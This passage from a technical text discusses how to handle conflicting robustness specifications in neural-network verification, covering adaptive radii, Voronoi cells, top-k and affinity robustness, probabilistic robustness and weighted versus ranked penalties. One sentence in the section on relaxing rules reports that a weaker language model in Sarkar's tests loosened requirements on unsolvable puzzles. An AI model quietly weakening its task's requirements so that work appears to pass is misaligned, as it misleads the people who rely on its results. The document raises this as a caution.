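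One remedy is to maximize the smallest radius first and the total second. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) offers a simpler one, which sets each radius to a fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest differently labeled example. If the fraction is at most one half, the radii of two differently labeled examples add up to at most the distance between them, so their balls don't overlap, provided the balls exclude their surface. In the first example, a fraction of one half gives radii of 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the cap reduces the last to 2. The total of 5 is the largest possible for balls without their surface. In the second example, all three radii, including B's, are 1.5.

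Chowdhury and Urner proved that a nearest-neighbor classifier can still learn with these radii. If every input has one true label, the classifier's error approaches zero as the data grow, even when random points from the balls replace the training examples. They conjecture that the same is true of other learning methods that would succeed on the original data.

They also showed that a uniform radius only slightly too large can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, which are equally common, have different labels and are 10 apart. At a radius of 9.9, a classifier can be robust at one of them and still correct on both. At 10.1, each ball contains the other input, so the classifier with the lowest robust error gets half of all inputs wrong.

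### Radii that change during training

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) sets each image's radius during training. On each pass through the dataset, the method attacks each image at a slightly larger radius than before. The radius grows if this attack fails and shrinks if attacks succeed at both the larger radius and the old one. The table compares this method with training at a fixed radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

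| Dataset | Attack radius | Ordinary accuracy, fixed | Ordinary accuracy, adaptive | Under attack, fixed | Under attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

Balaji and colleagues justify the method by saying that balls of the usual size around images of different classes overlap, so the fixed rules cannot all be satisfied. This is false for the CIFAR-10 training images. The closest pair with different labels is 54/255 apart, so the linear program would give every image the full radius of 8/255. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raises the same objection to adaptive radii in general.

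Their illustration supports a different and better argument. It shows a training image of a bird, and the ball around it contains pictures of deer that are not in the training set. Requiring the label "bird" throughout the ball then contradicts what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this happens for about 10 percent of attacked images. Many of the images that ended up with small radii do look ambiguous, but the method doesn't check for ambiguity. It shrinks a radius whenever the attack succeeds, which can also happen because the network is weak near that image.

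*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) combines adaptive radii with softer labels. The larger an image's radius, the less of the label's weight stays on the original class. At the cap of 8/255, about 31 percent of the weight goes to a random mix of classes. On CIFAR-10, one version of the network kept 73.4 percent accuracy under one standard attack and 61.9 percent under another at the same radius, so the first attack overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 11 points. A second version, trained with a loss designed to resist the second attack, scored 73.2 and 71.7 percent under the same attacks. In a separate test, adaptive radii without the softer labels did not significantly improve robustness.

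Max-margin adversarial training, an earlier adaptive method, has done poorly under stronger attacks. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 37.2 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while most of the other methods compared score between 48 and 52 percent.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that smaller radii can be harmless for some images. They selected CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could cause it to misclassify within a tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the training radius for these images to that tenth, or to zero, hardly changed the network's robustness on test images, and a suitable small radius improved ordinary accuracy. Reducing it for the other images badly damaged robustness. These results are averages, though, so they don't show that the network is as robust as before on new images resembling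 those trained with smaller radii.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces radii with Voronoi cells. Each example's rule covers its cell, which contains all inputs closer to that example than to any other. For the examples at 0, 3 and 10, the cells meet at 1.5 and 6.5. Cells share only their borders, so the rules are consistent except for ties there.

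However, only the nearest-neighbor classifier satisfies all of these rules, so one wrong label determines the answer throughout its cell. On MNIST, the Voronoi-trained network had 76.3 percent accuracy at a radius of 0.4, compared with 2.6 percent for a network trained at a fixed radius of 0.3. Part of that gap comes from testing the second network beyond its training radius. Averaged over all radii tested, the Voronoi network scored 0.81, and a network trained at 0.4 scored 0.76. On CIFAR-10, Voronoi and fixed-radius training both scored 0.29.

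### Answers that contain several classes

Some conflicts arise because the rule requires a single class where two are reasonable. EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, has one label per image, but a picture labeled "highway" may also show a river or a field. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, keep the radius and let the model output a set of classes.

A network is top-k robust at an input if the set of its k highest-scoring classes stays the same throughout the ball. This can be harder to satisfy for a larger k. If the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, a small change can swap the second and third classes, which changes the top two but not the top one. Relaxed top-K robustness therefore requires top-k robustness for at least one k from 1 to K.

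To certify this, the method needs a limit on how much the difference between any two scores can change within the radius. Suppose the limit is 1.5, K is 3, and the four highest scores are highway 5, river 4.6, pasture 2 and forest 1. For each k, the method takes the lowest score inside the set and subtracts the highest score outside it plus 1.5:

- k = 1: 5 − (4.6 + 1.5) = −1.1
- k = 2: 4.6 − (2 + 1.5) = 1.1
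- k = 3: 2 − (1 + 1.5) = −0.5

Only the second margin is positive, so the network certifies the set "highway or river". If no margin were positive, it would reject the input. An attacker may still be able to change which of the two classes scores higher, but cannot add pasture to the set.

Affinity robustness also requires the engineer to list, before training, which groups of classes may appear together. The network certifies a set only if it fits inside one of these groups. A conflict between a highway image and a nearby river image disappears if the two classes share a group, but a conflict between a highway and a forest remains if no group contains both.

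The results below are for a Euclidean radius of 0.141. An answer counts as correct if the certified set contains the label.

| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | affinity: any class with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | the same, plus the two crop classes together | 81.9% | 15.1% |
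| CIFAR-100 | one class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | affinity: the 20 official groups | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | one class | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from the easier test, since a set of five classes is more likely to contain the label than one class is. Some of it is real, however, because on CIFAR-100 the top-5 network certified a single class for 5 percent of the images that the ordinary robust network had rejected. The relaxation also helped where the labels are most arbitrary. In EuroSAT, the ordinary network rejected 39 percent of the highway images, and the top-3 network certified 72 percent of those.

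If K equals the number of classes, every network passes, because the set of all classes never changes. Affinity groups are safer than a large K because someone has to decide in advance which confusions are acceptable. Even then, a set is useful only if the next step can handle more than one class. A land-use map can, since it can record "highway or river", but a set of advisories doesn't work for an aircraft because it has to follow a single one.

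### Tolerating a small share of violations

An ordinary robustness rule fails if even one input in the ball gets a different class. Probabilistic robustness tolerates a share κ of such inputs. A classifier h satisfies it at x if

P(h(x′) ≠ h(x)) ≤ κ

where x′ is a random point in the ball around x and κ is below one half.

This removes some conflicts but not all. With a radius of 2, the balls around A at 0 and B at 3 overlap from 1 to 2, which is a quarter of each ball. Any output there violates the rule for at least one example, so the two shares of violations add up to at least 25 percent. The rules therefore still contradict each other at κ = 0.1, but at κ = 0.125 a classifier that switches from A to B at 1.5 satisfies both. In general, two differently labeled examples conflict if their balls overlap by more than 2κ of a ball's volume.

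Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, proved a limit that follows the same logic. For a radius ε in the maximum norm and n input coordinates, the highest possible probabilistic robust accuracy is no greater than the highest possible ordinary robust accuracy at the smaller radius

ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

If the balls of two examples overlap by at most 2κ, the examples are at least twice this smaller radius apart, so an ordinary robust classifier can classify both correctly at that radius.

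With one coordinate and κ = 0.1, the smaller radius is 80 percent of ε. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 1/1,900 of ε. Bayes error therefore still limits probabilistic robustness, but for photographs this limit is barely stricter than the one on ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Sun put the limit on probabilistic robustness for image data more than 27 points above the limit on ordinary robustness. That difference is probably too large, because it depends on their doubtful ceiling of 67.49 percent for CIFAR-10.

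In tests at a radius of 2/255 and κ = 0.1, a network trained for probabilistic robustness reached 90.6 percent on CIFAR-10. The best certified accuracy at that radius in the recent comparisons was 65.08 percent. Voting among 100 random neighbors of each input raised the network's result only to 90.8 percent, but it raised the result of a network trained with simple data augmentation from 76.1 to 81.4 percent.

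The weaker rule suits random disturbances such as sensor noise. It offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for the points where the classifier fails. Here the theory guarantees an optimal classifier full robustness only within 1/1,900 of the radius, which is too small to cover a change of one brightness step in one pixel. Developers who choose the weaker rule can still use adversarial training. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that train for the weaker rule, observes that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product.

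### Penalties and strict priorities

An engineer can also keep every rule and let the solver break some of them at a price. A slack variable measures by how much an output breaks a rule. For R1 and R2 at an input where they clash, the problem becomes:

minimize w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, subject to y ≥ 2 − s₁, y ≤ 1 + s₂, and s₁, s₂ ≥ 0

The two slacks must add up to at least 1. If w₁ is larger, the solution is y = 2, and only R2 is violated. If the weights are equal, every output from 1 to 2 is optimal.

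With equal weights, squaring the slacks makes y = 1.5 the only solution, and it breaks both rules. Such a compromise can be worse than following either rule. If one rule requires a vehicle to steer at −1 around an obstacle and another requires it to steer at 1, equally weighted squared penalties give a steering value of 0, which sends the vehicle straight at the obstacle.

Weights can also hide a violated safety rule. Suppose a violation adds 1,000 to the loss, each misclassified training example adds 1, and a network can obey the safety rule only by misclassifying 1,500 of 50,000 examples. Breaking the rule gives a lower loss:

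| Network | Total loss | Average loss per example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks the safety rule | 1,000 | 0.02 | 100% |
| obeys the safety rule | 1,500 | 0.03 | 97% |

Anyone who looks only at loss and accuracy will choose the unsafe network. A weight above 1,500 would prevent this, but if the dataset and the conflict both double, the weight has to exceed 3,000.

Strictly ranking the rules avoids the exchange. The solver first minimizes violation of the most important rule, then holds that violation fixed while minimizing violation of the next rule, and so on. Here it would find a network that satisfies the safety rule and makes 1,500 errors, so the engineer would see the effect of the safety rule in the accuracy figure. OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks its rules by authority.

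Under a strict ranking, if two top-ranked requirements can't both hold exactly, cutting their combined violation from 0.002 to 0.001 takes precedence over any number of correct labels. To avoid this, the engineer can set a tolerance at each level and let the solver move on once it meets that tolerance. Gradient descent may miss the optimum, so neither weights nor rankings guarantee that a network trained this way obeys the rule, and only a verifier can show that it does.

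### Relaxing until the verifier succeeds

Any remedy that loosens a rule can be taken so far that a useless network passes verification. The radius can shrink to zero, the answer can include every class, the classifier can reject every input, and a safety rule's weight can fall to zero. An engineer who keeps loosening a specification until the proof succeeds may lose the protection the rule was meant to provide.

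Adaptive radii show how this can happen gradually. At 16/255, the adaptive ImageNet network correctly classified 22.7 percent of attacked images, compared with 35.8 percent for the network trained at the full radius throughout. The adaptive network could look perfectly robust if judged by its own smaller radii. The examples that lose protection are the hard ones, where an attack is most likely to succeed. Language models can relax requirements in the same way, as the weaker model in Sarkar's tests did with unsolvable puzzles.

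Before loosening a rule because a proof failed, the engineer needs a minimal conflict, with a certificate where possible, showing that no function can satisfy the requirements. Without one, a larger network, more training or a stronger verifier is usually the better response. For the same reason, computing radii from the data before training, as Chowdhury and Urner do, is safer than choosing them based on the network's failures.

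If there is a real conflict, the engineer should record the exception as precisely as the rule. For R2, the engineer would write that the limit of 1 does not apply from 4 to 5.5, list the two conflicts that made the exception necessary, and give the reason for keeping R1 and the label instead. If engineers later correct both R1 and the label, they can restore R2.

The engineer should also record how many real inputs the rule no longer covers. Logged data are a better measure of this than the size of the region, because most inputs may fall inside a small part of the input space. If none of 3,000 independent inputs from normal use falls between 4 and 5.5, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 0.1 percent of such inputs do. The engineer should count separately for each class and each group of people, since the uncovered inputs can come almost entirely from one of them even when their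 overall share is small. For a classifier that abstains, the equivalent figure is the rejection rate.

After the change, the whole specification needs another check, because correcting a label can remove one conflict and create another, for example with the robustness ball of a neighboring example. The verifier then has to run again on the network. Testing the network against the original rule inside the exempted region also helps, because an output of 1.1 at 5.2 is still much better than one of 4, even though R2 no longer applies there.

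The decision to relax the rule or correct the data belongs to the rule's owner, the person or group who knows why the rule exists and answers for the harm if it fails. For example, a verifier can show where an ACAS Xu network ranks "clear of conflict" last when the other aircraft is far away, but deciding whether to allow this takes knowledge of collision avoidance. The decision should not be left to the engineer who needs the proof to succeed, because that engineer has an interest in a looser rule.
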